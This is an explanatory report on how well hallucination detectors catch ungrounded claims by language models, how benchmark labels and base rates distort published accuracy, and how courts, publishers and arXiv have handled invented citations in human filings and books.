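Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats and errors that vary. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors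 that varied but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones. It probably fell below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so get higher scores than errors that never change.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Sampling may therefore miss a larger share of errors as models improve, even if the total number falls. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in today's best models.

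Sampling is also a poor substitute for reading the source when there is one. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) ran SelfCheckGPT on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from web passages. With GPT-4-mini supplying the extra answers, it caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, but only 21% of its flags were correct. The published figures imply that about 18% of all the answers were hallucinated, so random flags would have been correct almost as often. An LLM judge that read the passages caught 86% of the hallucinated answers, and 48% of its flags were correct. The test may understate SelfCheckGPT's performance, because it used only three extra answers, all from a different model than the one that wrote the original.

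### Reading the network's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses the activity inside a language model to predict whether an answer is wrong. Researchers record this activity for many answers, label each answer as correct or incorrect, and train the probe on the labeled recordings. A trained probe runs very quickly, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies seldom give to users of their commercial models.

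Probes did better than sampling on repeated, or "self-consistent", errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, Tan and colleagues report that a probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on repeated errors and 0.92 on varying ones. When they trained the probe on trivia and tested it on science, the figures fell to 0.73 and 0.91. A probe trained on one subject may therefore do worse on another, especially on repeated errors.

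Another approach uses attention. As a model writes each word, it gives the earlier words weights that affect how much each contributes to the prediction. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, use these weights to check clinical summaries. For each word of the summary, their software averages the weights over the whole network, adds them up within each sentence of the source, and keeps the largest total:

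word score = max over source sentences S of (Σ attention to the words in S)

The score of a summary sentence is the average or the highest of its word scores, depending on the model. Attention should be concentrated on one part of the source for a supported sentence and spread thinly for an invented one. In one example, the lowest-scoring sentence in a summary was a false claim that the doctor had emphasized the need to investigate further.

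The attention-based method had an AUROC of 0.767 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which had extra medical training, but only 0.586 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. A simpler method, which measures how similar each summary sentence is to the closest source sentence, scored 0.764 and 0.697 on the same models. The attention-based method was therefore barely better for the medical model and worse for Qwen3-8B, though it needs hardly any extra computing.

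Even these results may slightly overstate how well the method works, because Yan and colleagues report whichever way of combining the word scores worked best for each model. The labels came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers checked only 100 of them by hand. A more basic limitation is that a model can attend closely to a sentence that prescribes 5 mg and still write 50 mg.

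### When the detector makes the same mistake

A detector built on a language model has learned from much of the same text as the model it checks. If both have learned the same false association, the detector may approve the error. Even when given the source, the detector may fill a gap with information from its training. For instance, it might accept "2016 London mayoral election" because the year matches its training data, although the source, a BBC article, never mentions the year.

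A different model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. This may be partly because Llama is much larger and contains more knowledge, so the result doesn't show that equally capable models would share so few errors.

They then let a second model read the first model's answers and trained another probe on the second model's activity. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the AUROC rose as follows:

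| Second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 |

Using a judge model from another company helped a little, but using a larger one helped more. A larger judge is hard to find when the answer comes from the most capable model available. Giving the judge a source avoids part of the problem, because a judge with the hospital's guideline doesn't have to rely on its training for the correct dose.

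### Why published accuracy is often too high

A detector's reported accuracy depends heavily on the test data. HaluEval, a popular collection, contains hallucinations that researchers produced by telling GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on such examples that reached an F1 of 0.996. The same kind of detector reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' own collection. In both of these, the models had made their errors without being told to. Deliberate errors seem to have a recognizable style that natural ones lack.

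The LLM judge and the trained detector also did worse on longer sources. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is only about two pages, much shorter than many contracts or medical guidelines.

The labels can be wrong too. Many studies label an answer automatically with ROUGE, which measures how many words the answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. They often count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the reference for Tim Mitchell's birthplace is "Detroit" and a model writes "Tim Mitchell was born in Detroit". Only one of the six words matches, so the score is 0.29 and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference for Lora Johnston's birthday is "May 30, 1989", the wrong answer "May 30, 1998" scores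 0.67 and counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detectors under ROUGE labels and under labels from an LLM judge. In a check of 200 answers, the judge's labels matched human verdicts much more closely than ROUGE's did. One simple detector uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's words were by its own estimate. For one model and set of questions, this detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less in the same test, from 0.836 to 0.729.

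Simple rules based on answer length often did as well as the sophisticated detectors. One reason, as the Detroit example suggests, is that ROUGE penalizes long answers, so a detector can seem accurate by flagging them whether or not they are wrong.

Labels from a language model have a different bias. Chen and colleagues tested an LLM judge whose prompt included a few examples. Its F1 was 0.93 against labels from a language model but 0.69 against labels that people had verified. The language model's labels seem to have come from nearly the same judge without the examples, so the 0.93 mostly measures how often two versions of one judge agreed, including where both were wrong.

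Human labels are expensive and not perfect either. After two rounds of training, the people who labelled TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence.

Some tests also give detectors credit for flagging answers that already contain a warning, such as "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues examined seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. When the models were free to say "I don't know", the detectors missed 31% of the answers that expressed uncertainty, but 50% of the confident errors that persisted under every rewording. The 50% figure is rough because these errors made up only 4% of the cases and results varied widely between detectors. Detectors that used the models' internal activity did best on these errors.

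### What commercial filters check

Companies sell detectors to businesses that build their own chatbots. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, offers a filter called a contextual grounding check in its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the filter needs a source, the user's question and the model's response, which it scores for grounding and for relevance to the question. For example, a source states that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The response "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score.

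The business chooses a threshold for each score. If both thresholds are 0.7, the filter blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either measure. A higher threshold stops more ungrounded answers but also more good ones. The stricter of two versions lowers the score for any information that the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the other allows for reasoning. The stricter version might therefore penalize the claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, because the Wikipedia paragraph gives only the dates.

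Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes another product that compares text with sources the customer supplies. It has a fast mode that gives only a verdict and a slower one that explains it. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites the text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, the model writes that the interest rate is 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The software changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%."

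The new answer matches the figure in the source but leaves out the date, so a reader in 2026 could mistake an old rate for the current one. In another example, the software changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane because the source names Jane. If the chatbot had fetched the wrong patient's record, the correction would replace the right name with a wrong one. Microsoft therefore tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

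Both filters depend on having a source, which Microsoft's software requires as an input. The three chatbots invented meanings for PGGB without searching the web, so such a filter would have had no document to compare with their answers. A developer could add a search to find one, but the filter would then depend on what the search returned. Neither company's description of its filter gives accuracy figures, so customers have to test the filters on their own documents.

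AWS also sells a filter based on formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a document, such as an employee benefits policy, and the software turns it into logical rules with defined variables. The customer reviews and tests these rules. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and a logic program checks whether they fit the rules.

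Suppose a policy on prescription charges contains the rule that patients in Wales pay nothing, and an answer says that a patient there must pay. If the software translates the conversation as "country = Wales, charge due = yes", it can prove that the answer breaks the rule. But the answer may pass if the policy has no variable for the country. In a similar example from AWS, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may count as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake.

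The guarantee therefore covers the logical step but not the translation before it, which depends on a language model. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that if confidence in a translation is below a set threshold, the software reports it as ambiguous instead of giving a verdict. A translation above the threshold can still be wrong. The check suits rules with clear conditions, such as eligibility for a benefit, but is of little use for a summary of a conversation or a question about an artist. It only reports problems, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

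### Why most warnings can be false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if ungrounded claims are rare. Suppose 5% of claims are ungrounded, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of grounded claims and 90% of ungrounded ones. Among 1,000 claims, 50 are ungrounded, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 grounded claims, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

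The detector also misses some ungrounded claims. Any given claim has a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 chance of being ungrounded and escaping detection. If errors are independent, the chance that a report with 100 claims contains at least one such miss is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. The same detector gives very different results when ungrounded claims are more or less common:

| Share of claims that are ungrounded | Flags per 100 claims | Share of flags that are correct | Chance of at least one miss in 100 claims |
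|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42 | 86% | 98% |
| 5% | 14 | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 11 | 8% | 10% |

Changing the detector's threshold reduces false flags at the expense of more missed claims, or the reverse. If the detector flagged 1% of grounded claims and caught 60% of ungrounded ones, 76% of its flags would be correct in the 5% case, but the chance of at least one miss in a 100-claim report would rise to 87%.

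Test collections can hide this effect because they often contain far more hallucinations than ordinary use. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose questions likely to produce hallucinations, and 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are hallucinated. The LLM judge caught 82% of these with a precision of 60%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the other answers. If 5% of answers were hallucinated and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only 13% of its flags would be correct.

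### Using detectors to decide what to check first

These numbers are a reason not to let a detector block answers by itself. If a single flag blocked the whole answer, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of grounded claims would block 65% of error-free answers containing ten claims.

The same detector is much more useful for telling a person where to look. If 5% of claims were ungrounded, the person would check 14 out of every 100 claims and find nine out of ten of the ungrounded ones. Only about 0.6% of the remaining 86 claims would be ungrounded. A detector that works claim by claim, such as HallDetect, can also show the relevant passage next to each flagged claim, which makes checking faster. Oukelmoun and colleagues recommend using HallDetect to support human oversight, not to replace it. AWS's *Managing Hallucinations and Guardrails* treats filters as one of several layers of protection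 and suggests mandatory human review in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

Yan and colleagues used attention scores to choose which sentences in clinical summaries to set aside for a clinician to review. The source fully supported 61.7% of the sentences HuatuoGPT wrote. Setting aside the 20% with the lowest scores raised that share among the remaining sentences to 72.6%. It rose to 76.8% when 40% were set aside and to 80.4% when 60% were. With Qwen3-8B, even setting aside a large share of sentences raised the fully supported share only from 62.2% to about 65%.

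The HuatuoGPT figures imply that about 82% of the sentences in the lowest-scoring fifth lacked full support, so a clinician reviewing them would seldom encounter a false alarm. But that fifth contained only about 43% of all the sentences without full support. The other 57% or so appeared in the summary without a warning.

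## Can the people who use the answers be relied on to check them?

A clinician who reviews only the sentences that a detector flags won't catch the ungrounded ones it misses. Finding those requires comparing every sentence with its source, which is slow. Two students spent ten hours checking ten answers for *HalluHard*, or about five minutes per claim. It took so long because they had to understand the academic papers before they could judge whether the papers supported the claims.

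### How much time checking leaves to save

A chatbot can write an answer with twelve claims in about a minute. If a full check takes an hour, using the chatbot saves time only when a person would need more than an hour to research and write the answer. That may well be true for a technical question, but the saving is much smaller than the chatbot's speed suggests. People who write from sources have to read them first, so by the time they finish writing they know where each claim came from. People who use a chatbot have to read the sources afterwards, which is easy to skip because the answer already looks finished.

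Some work is much quicker to check than to produce. A programmer can run a piece of code, and a reader can look up a single date in seconds. The five-minute figure applies to claims about research papers, which are among the slowest to check.

The obvious compromise is to check a few claims and trust the rest. The table shows how well this works for an answer with twelve claims, at five minutes per claim, if errors are independent and the reader never misses one:

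| Share of claims that are ungrounded | Chance that the answer contains at least one | Chance that checking three claims finds one | Average checking time per ungrounded claim found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 66% | 17 minutes |
| 5% | 46% | 14% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1% | 11% | 3% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

A spot check will usually expose a bad answer, but passing one is poor evidence that an answer is sound. If 5% of claims are ungrounded, nearly half of all answers contain at least one, but a reader who checks three claims per answer will find one in only about a seventh of answers.

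The last column suggests why people stop checking as models improve. At an error rate of 30%, a reader soon finds an error and learns to be careful. At 1%, a conscientious reader works for a whole day before finding one, and could naturally conclude that the checks are a waste of time. Whether they are depends on how much harm a single error can do, so skipping them may be reasonable for a pub quiz but not for a hospital's drug doses.

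### What makes readers trust an answer

People are more likely to check an answer if something about it makes them doubt it. Several experiments published in 2025 looked at which features of an answer raise or lower this doubt.

People can mistake a longer explanation for a sign that an answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This helps only to the extent that the model's confidence reflects its accuracy, which it doesn't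 when the model repeats the same error every time.

Citations can also raise people's trust in an answer without supporting it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues gave people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but this may be because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it.

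For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomized experiment with a sample representative of the US population. On average, people trusted AI search less than ordinary search. Links and citations raised their trust in AI search, even when the links were wrong or invented.

A third experiment seems to conflict with these results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, but sources made them rely less on its wrong answers. The most likely reason for the difference is that sources help readers who open them and can see that they don't support the answer, but reassure readers who only notice the links. The studies also differed in whether they measured people's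 stated trust in an answer or their use of it.

Warnings have had mixed results too. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), people researched and compared products using either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. Those using the AI tool were faster, and their decisions were about as accurate when its information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, some users saw colours marking information that was likely to be wrong. They spotted substantially more of the errors and made better decisions.

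Li and Aral, by contrast, found that highlighting a model's confidence made people less willing to trust and share its answers, whether that confidence was high or low. A marker that lowers trust in every answer doesn't help readers decide what to check. The colours in the shopping experiment helped because they marked specific information that really was doubtful, so a product that copied the idea would depend on the accuracy of its detector.

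The participants in these experiments had little at stake. If any group of users can be relied on to check answers, it should be lawyers. A lawyer who files an invented case risks money and reputation. Lawyers also have a legal duty to check, and they usually have access to a database where a missing case is easy to notice.

### Four lawyers and no check

In November 2025, a federal court in Mississippi could not find some of the authorities cited in a dispute over legal fees, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. Tom Withers, a lawyer, had sued the City of Aberdeen, saying it had not paid him properly for his work on another case. Both sides' filings cited invented authorities. The court took up the matter "on its own initiative", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show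 Cause* (2025).

Each side had two lawyers, one from another state and one from Mississippi. The out-of-state lawyer for Withers had used an AI tool to draft a filing, and the city's had used one for research. Neither verified the results. The two local lawyers did not use AI in their own work and did not know that their colleagues had. One signed without checking the sources, and the other let his colleague sign for him. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case.

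Two lawyers had nominally checked each filing. If each had independently caught 90% of invented cases, only 1% would have got through. But a lawyer who signs assuming a colleague has checked adds no protection, and in this suit the colleague hadn't checked either. Aycock called the case an example of the risk in "serving as a rubberstamp".

Looking up a case by name in a legal database takes a minute or two, much less than reading the judgment closely, and would have been enough to show that these cases did not exist. The effort of checking therefore can't explain these failures.

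Ignorance only partly explains these failures. The lawyer who drafted the filing for Withers testified in January 2026 that she had not known AI could invent sources. Yet two months after she apologized to the court, she submitted filings with hallucinations in a Louisiana bankruptcy case, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026). The city's out-of-state lawyer was a partner in a firm whose AI policy required lawyers to verify citations independently. Aycock found that she also knew her research tool was not designed to produce Mississippi case law and used it anyway.

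### Removing the quotation marks

It takes more work to discover that a real case does not contain what a brief attributes to it. This was the difficulty in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute about advance payment of legal costs. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) sets out the sequence of events in her letter of 1 July.

The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained made-up citations, quotations and statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief.

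The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false statements of law. For example, the corrected brief still cited a real 2002 decision, Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp., for the principle that people who manage a company nearly always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. The decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle.

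Removing the quotation marks made the brief harder to check in one sense. A reader can search a judgment for a quoted sentence and quickly see that it is missing, but has to read the whole judgment to be sure that it doesn't support a paraphrase. When the defendants objected again, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. Perconti is a real case, but that doesn't show that it supported them. *HalluHard* measures this gap by checking the reference and the content separately.

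The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the search tool he used. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and over 200 of its staff had already taken a course on AI ethics by the time he filed the brief. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

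Unlike the filings in Mississippi, this brief did get some kind of check, but the false statements remained, both then and after the other side had pointed out where they were. A person who believes an argument is right may look for the smallest change that makes the citation acceptable, when it would be better to ask whether the source supports the argument at all.

### A case that nobody could find

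The third example comes from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In October 2026, the High Court heard a challenge to a CPS decision to continue the prosecution of a child. The written record of that decision, which a senior Crown prosecutor had compiled, referred three times to a 2024 case called R v J. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that both sides agreed that no such case exists.

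The prosecutor said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant R v JTB, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The child's lawyers argued that this case did not contain the principles in the record either, and that the principles were wrong in law. The judges found the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, which depended on whether the principles themselves were wrong. The child's lawyer accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others.

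The court treated the principles as sound even though the source cited for them did not exist. That was reasonable because the judges could test the principles against other law. A reader without legal training could not have done so and would have had only the false citation to go on.

The court did not say how R v J got into the record, so this is not a proven AI hallucination. People also misremember case names. It is understandable to suspect AI, though, because in July 2026 the CPS had admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

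### What the court counts measure

Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a public list of such incidents in the United Kingdom. When he wrote about the first one in February 2025, he knew of only two or three. By 28 October 2026, the list had 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He had expected better technology to make the problem insignificant by then.

The list includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with false citations that may not have come from AI. Lee also warns that it counts research entries, which are not necessarily separate judgments. About a quarter of the entries come from employment tribunals, and 17% from the High Court.

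Such a count can't tell anyone how often people fail to check, because it is the product of several unknown quantities:

recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with a false citation left in × share of those that someone notices and records

The number of recorded cases can rise sharply even if users are no more careless than before. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints filed in four county courts in California and Oklahoma between 2020 and 2026. In Santa Clara County, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints that showed signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If the other quantities stayed the same, an increase of that size would make the number of recorded cases six to seven times as large.

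The estimate is uncertain. On one sample of complaints, changing one setting in the detection software raised the share flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimates against documented hallucination cases, and they warn against using such software to accuse individuals.

The last quantity in the formula, the share of false citations that someone notices, is the hardest to estimate. Courts are unusually good at noticing them, since an opponent has every reason to look for faults and a judge may want to read the cited case. Nobody has either role when an employee sends a summary to a manager. Even in court, a list of this kind probably captures more invented cases than false descriptions of real ones, because it is easier to prove that a case does not exist. The list also omits every error that a lawyer caught before filing, so it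 records only the failures of checking.

On Lee's provisional classification, 64% of the entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, including lawyers who represented themselves. Another 18% concern lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. These shares don't show that people without lawyers check less carefully, and Lee says that they do not establish comparative rates. If people without lawyers made 80% of all the filings written with AI, for instance, a 64% share of the incidents would mean that they had fewer incidents per filing than everyone else.

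### A book that went to a fact-checker

People who use AI can also hand the checking to a specialist, and a case from publishing tests this arrangement. Steven Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude while working on *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects the idea of truth, which came out on 12 May 2026. He says he marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher.

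Five days after publication, the New York Times asked him about several quotations that seemed false or misattributed. He confirmed the next evening that AI had hallucinated them, and took responsibility. The errors were of different kinds:

- The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejected quotations attributed to them. Barrett said that hers misrepresented her views on emotions and truth.
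- A quotation from Meredith Broussard was from a radio interview, but the book attributed it to one of her own books.
- A quotation from Lee McIntyre included several words he had not used, although he said that it did not misrepresent him.

The Broussard quotation was real but had the wrong source. Broussard would have confirmed to a fact-checker that she had said it, and only someone who opened the book would have found the mistake. The McIntyre quotation would probably have passed a check of its meaning, and only a word-by-word comparison would have caught the error.

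Kyle Orland of Ars Technica suggested that the errors got through because fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author copied direct quotations word for word, so they spend their time on other things. That assumption is sensible for human authors, who may misunderstand a person's view but seldom make up a quotation. A language model writes an invented quotation as easily as a real one, so checking habits that developed around human mistakes can miss the most common machine mistakes.

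Rosenbaum told Orland that the fact-checking had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". Nobody can judge that claim without knowing how many errors the checker removed. Some false quotations might have reached the checker and passed, while others might never have been marked as coming from AI. Any system that relies on authors to label what needs checking has this second weakness, because months later a sentence pasted from a chatbot looks the same in their notes as one copied from an interview.

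Wired magazine had published an excerpt from the book on 14 May. After the errors came to light, its editors added a note saying that their fact-checkers had verified all the quotations in the excerpt, which was short enough to check in full. Tracing 300 quotations in a whole book, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours. That is little compared with the months it takes to write a book, but far more than most people will spend checking text that a chatbot produced in minutes.

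## What limits on use have been proposed or imposed?

Wired's editors could verify every quotation in their excerpt because it was short. Few chatbot users will check that thoroughly, so some researchers and institutions try to limit the damage by restricting what people may use a model for, or by deciding in advance who is responsible for its mistakes.

| What the limit covers | Example | Who enforces it |
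|---|---|---|
| The task | Use models only to rewrite text that the user supplies | The user |
| The field | Suspend researchers who submit invented references | Judges, moderators, editors |
| The product | Train models to admit uncertainty | The company that makes the model |
| Legal liability | Order a company to stop spreading a false answer | Courts and regulators |

### Using models only to rewrite supplied text

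*To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes limiting models to changing the form of accurate material that the user supplies, for example by turning a list of facts into prose. "Zero-shot" means that the model has had no specific training for that material or form.

In their example, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 on 1 October 2023 to summarize the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The summary wrongly stated that organizations need explicit consent to process personal data. Consent is only one of several legal grounds, and an employer, for instance, can process bank details to pay wages. They then gave the model a list of facts adapted from the British data protection regulator's guidance and asked it to turn the list into a summary. This time the summary correctly described consent as one ground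 among many.

The same rule can sort other requests:

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarize the GDPR." | Barred | The facts come from the model's weights |
| "Turn this list of facts about the GDPR into two paragraphs." | Permitted | The user has supplied and vetted the facts |
| "Turn this list into two paragraphs and add an example for each legal ground." | Partly barred | The examples come from the weights |
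| "Find the regulator's guidance and summarize it." | Barred | Software chooses the source, and nobody has vetted it |

One pair of prompts to an old model illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. The main advantage is that the output is much easier to check. A reader can compare two paragraphs with a list of ten facts in a few minutes, while finding and reading a source for each claim takes much longer.

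However, models also add claims to text they have been given. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention models that call nonexistent functions when asked to write code with an obscure library. They suggest also giving the model the library's documentation. But their claim that the method "can ensure LLMs tell the truth" is too strong. The small medical model that Yan and colleagues studied wrote many sentences that its source did not fully support, though the leading models that Hu and colleagues tested made almost no errors once they had the scientists' profiles. The restriction makes ungrounded claims rarer and easier to find, but someone still has to check the output for them.

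Limiting chatbots to working with facts the user supplies also rules out much of what people want from them. A person who doesn't know the legal grounds in the GDPR, for example, can't supply a list of them, and one who does mostly needs help with the writing. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest uses in science where the scientist already has the facts, such as moving data between laboratory machines with different formats, writing code to draw a graph, and rewriting a paper in plain language for the public. Nobody enforces the limit, so it works only for people careful enough to adopt it.

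### The case against chatbots as search tools

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender object to using a language model in place of a search engine. In *Situating Search* (2022) they responded to a proposal by Google researchers for a single model that would answer questions as a human expert might. Their argument applies even when the answers are correct. People often begin a search without knowing exactly what they want to ask, and they learn by comparing results and changing the question. A list of links also lets them see who is behind each page, so someone looking up a drug's side effects can tell a hospital's advice from the manufacturer's and from a forum post. A chatbot merges these into one fluent answer, and a user who gets used to such answers has less practice judging sources.

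Defenders can reply that chatbots now search the web and give links, so users can still compare sources. Many questions also have one short answer, such as when a museum closes, and comparing ten pages adds little. Chatbots with web search handle such questions well, as the SimpleQA results showed.

The reply about links holds only if people open the links. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI Overview appeared. Some users who didn't click probably had all they needed, so the drop doesn't measure how much checking was lost. But it fits Shah and Bender's prediction that people will see less of the sources. Their argument is stronger for questions on which sources disagree or have a commercial interest than for simple facts such as the museum's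 closing time.

### Courts and journals hold the signer responsible

Courts have mostly left lawyers free to use AI and relied on duties that already existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments are sound after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule applies whether an invented case came from software or from a colleague, and judges can fine lawyers who break it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the duty of competence also applies to the use of AI, and lawyers should verify its output as far as the task requires.

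In June 2025, England's High Court said in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The penalties range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

Medical journals similarly hold human authors responsible for everything in a paper, including its references. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors does not accept a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for the work, and requires authors to disclose how they used AI. Journals usually correct or retract a faulty article, as happened with the one that cited bixonimania, but by then people may have read and cited it.

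These rules cover true claims as well as false ones, so a lawyer who cites an invented case for a correct principle has still broken the duty to check. But the rules take effect only after somebody notices a violation, a weakness that the Mississippi case exposed.

### A year's suspension from arXiv

The preprint server arXiv allows authors to use AI but makes every author responsible for the whole paper. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, then chair of its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation", 404 Media reported. Such evidence includes invented references and remarks the model left in the text, such as an instruction to replace sample figures with real ones. According to Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, authors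 who return after the ban must first get their papers through peer review elsewhere.

Dietterich argued that nothing else in a paper with such traces can be trusted. An invented reference may do little harm, but it shows that nobody read the text closely, and the same authors may have been just as careless with the data. The Next Web explains that the rule punishes unchecked output and doesn't try to establish who or what wrote the paper. It therefore doesn't depend on detecting AI prose, which is unreliable. TechSpot reports that moderators must flag and verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty, and that authors can appeal.

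Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Those papers predate the ban, so the findings don't show whether the penalty has worked.

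A severe penalty can deter people even if enforcement is patchy. Suppose a paper has 40 references and its author needs two minutes to confirm that each exists, or 80 minutes in all. If moderators caught only one in a hundred papers with an invented reference and suspended the author for a year, submitting such a paper would still lead to an average suspension of 3.65 days. An author who compared that with 80 minutes of work would check the references, but one who doesn't expect to be caught won't make the comparison.

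Software could raise the detection rate, since it is good at checking whether a paper exists. But a program that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references would flag about a third of error-free papers with 40 references (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). With 40,000 submissions a month, volunteers could have to examine some 13,000 papers a month by hand.

arXiv's volunteer moderators are already overstretched. Gault (2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In October, arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Dietterich said a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks.

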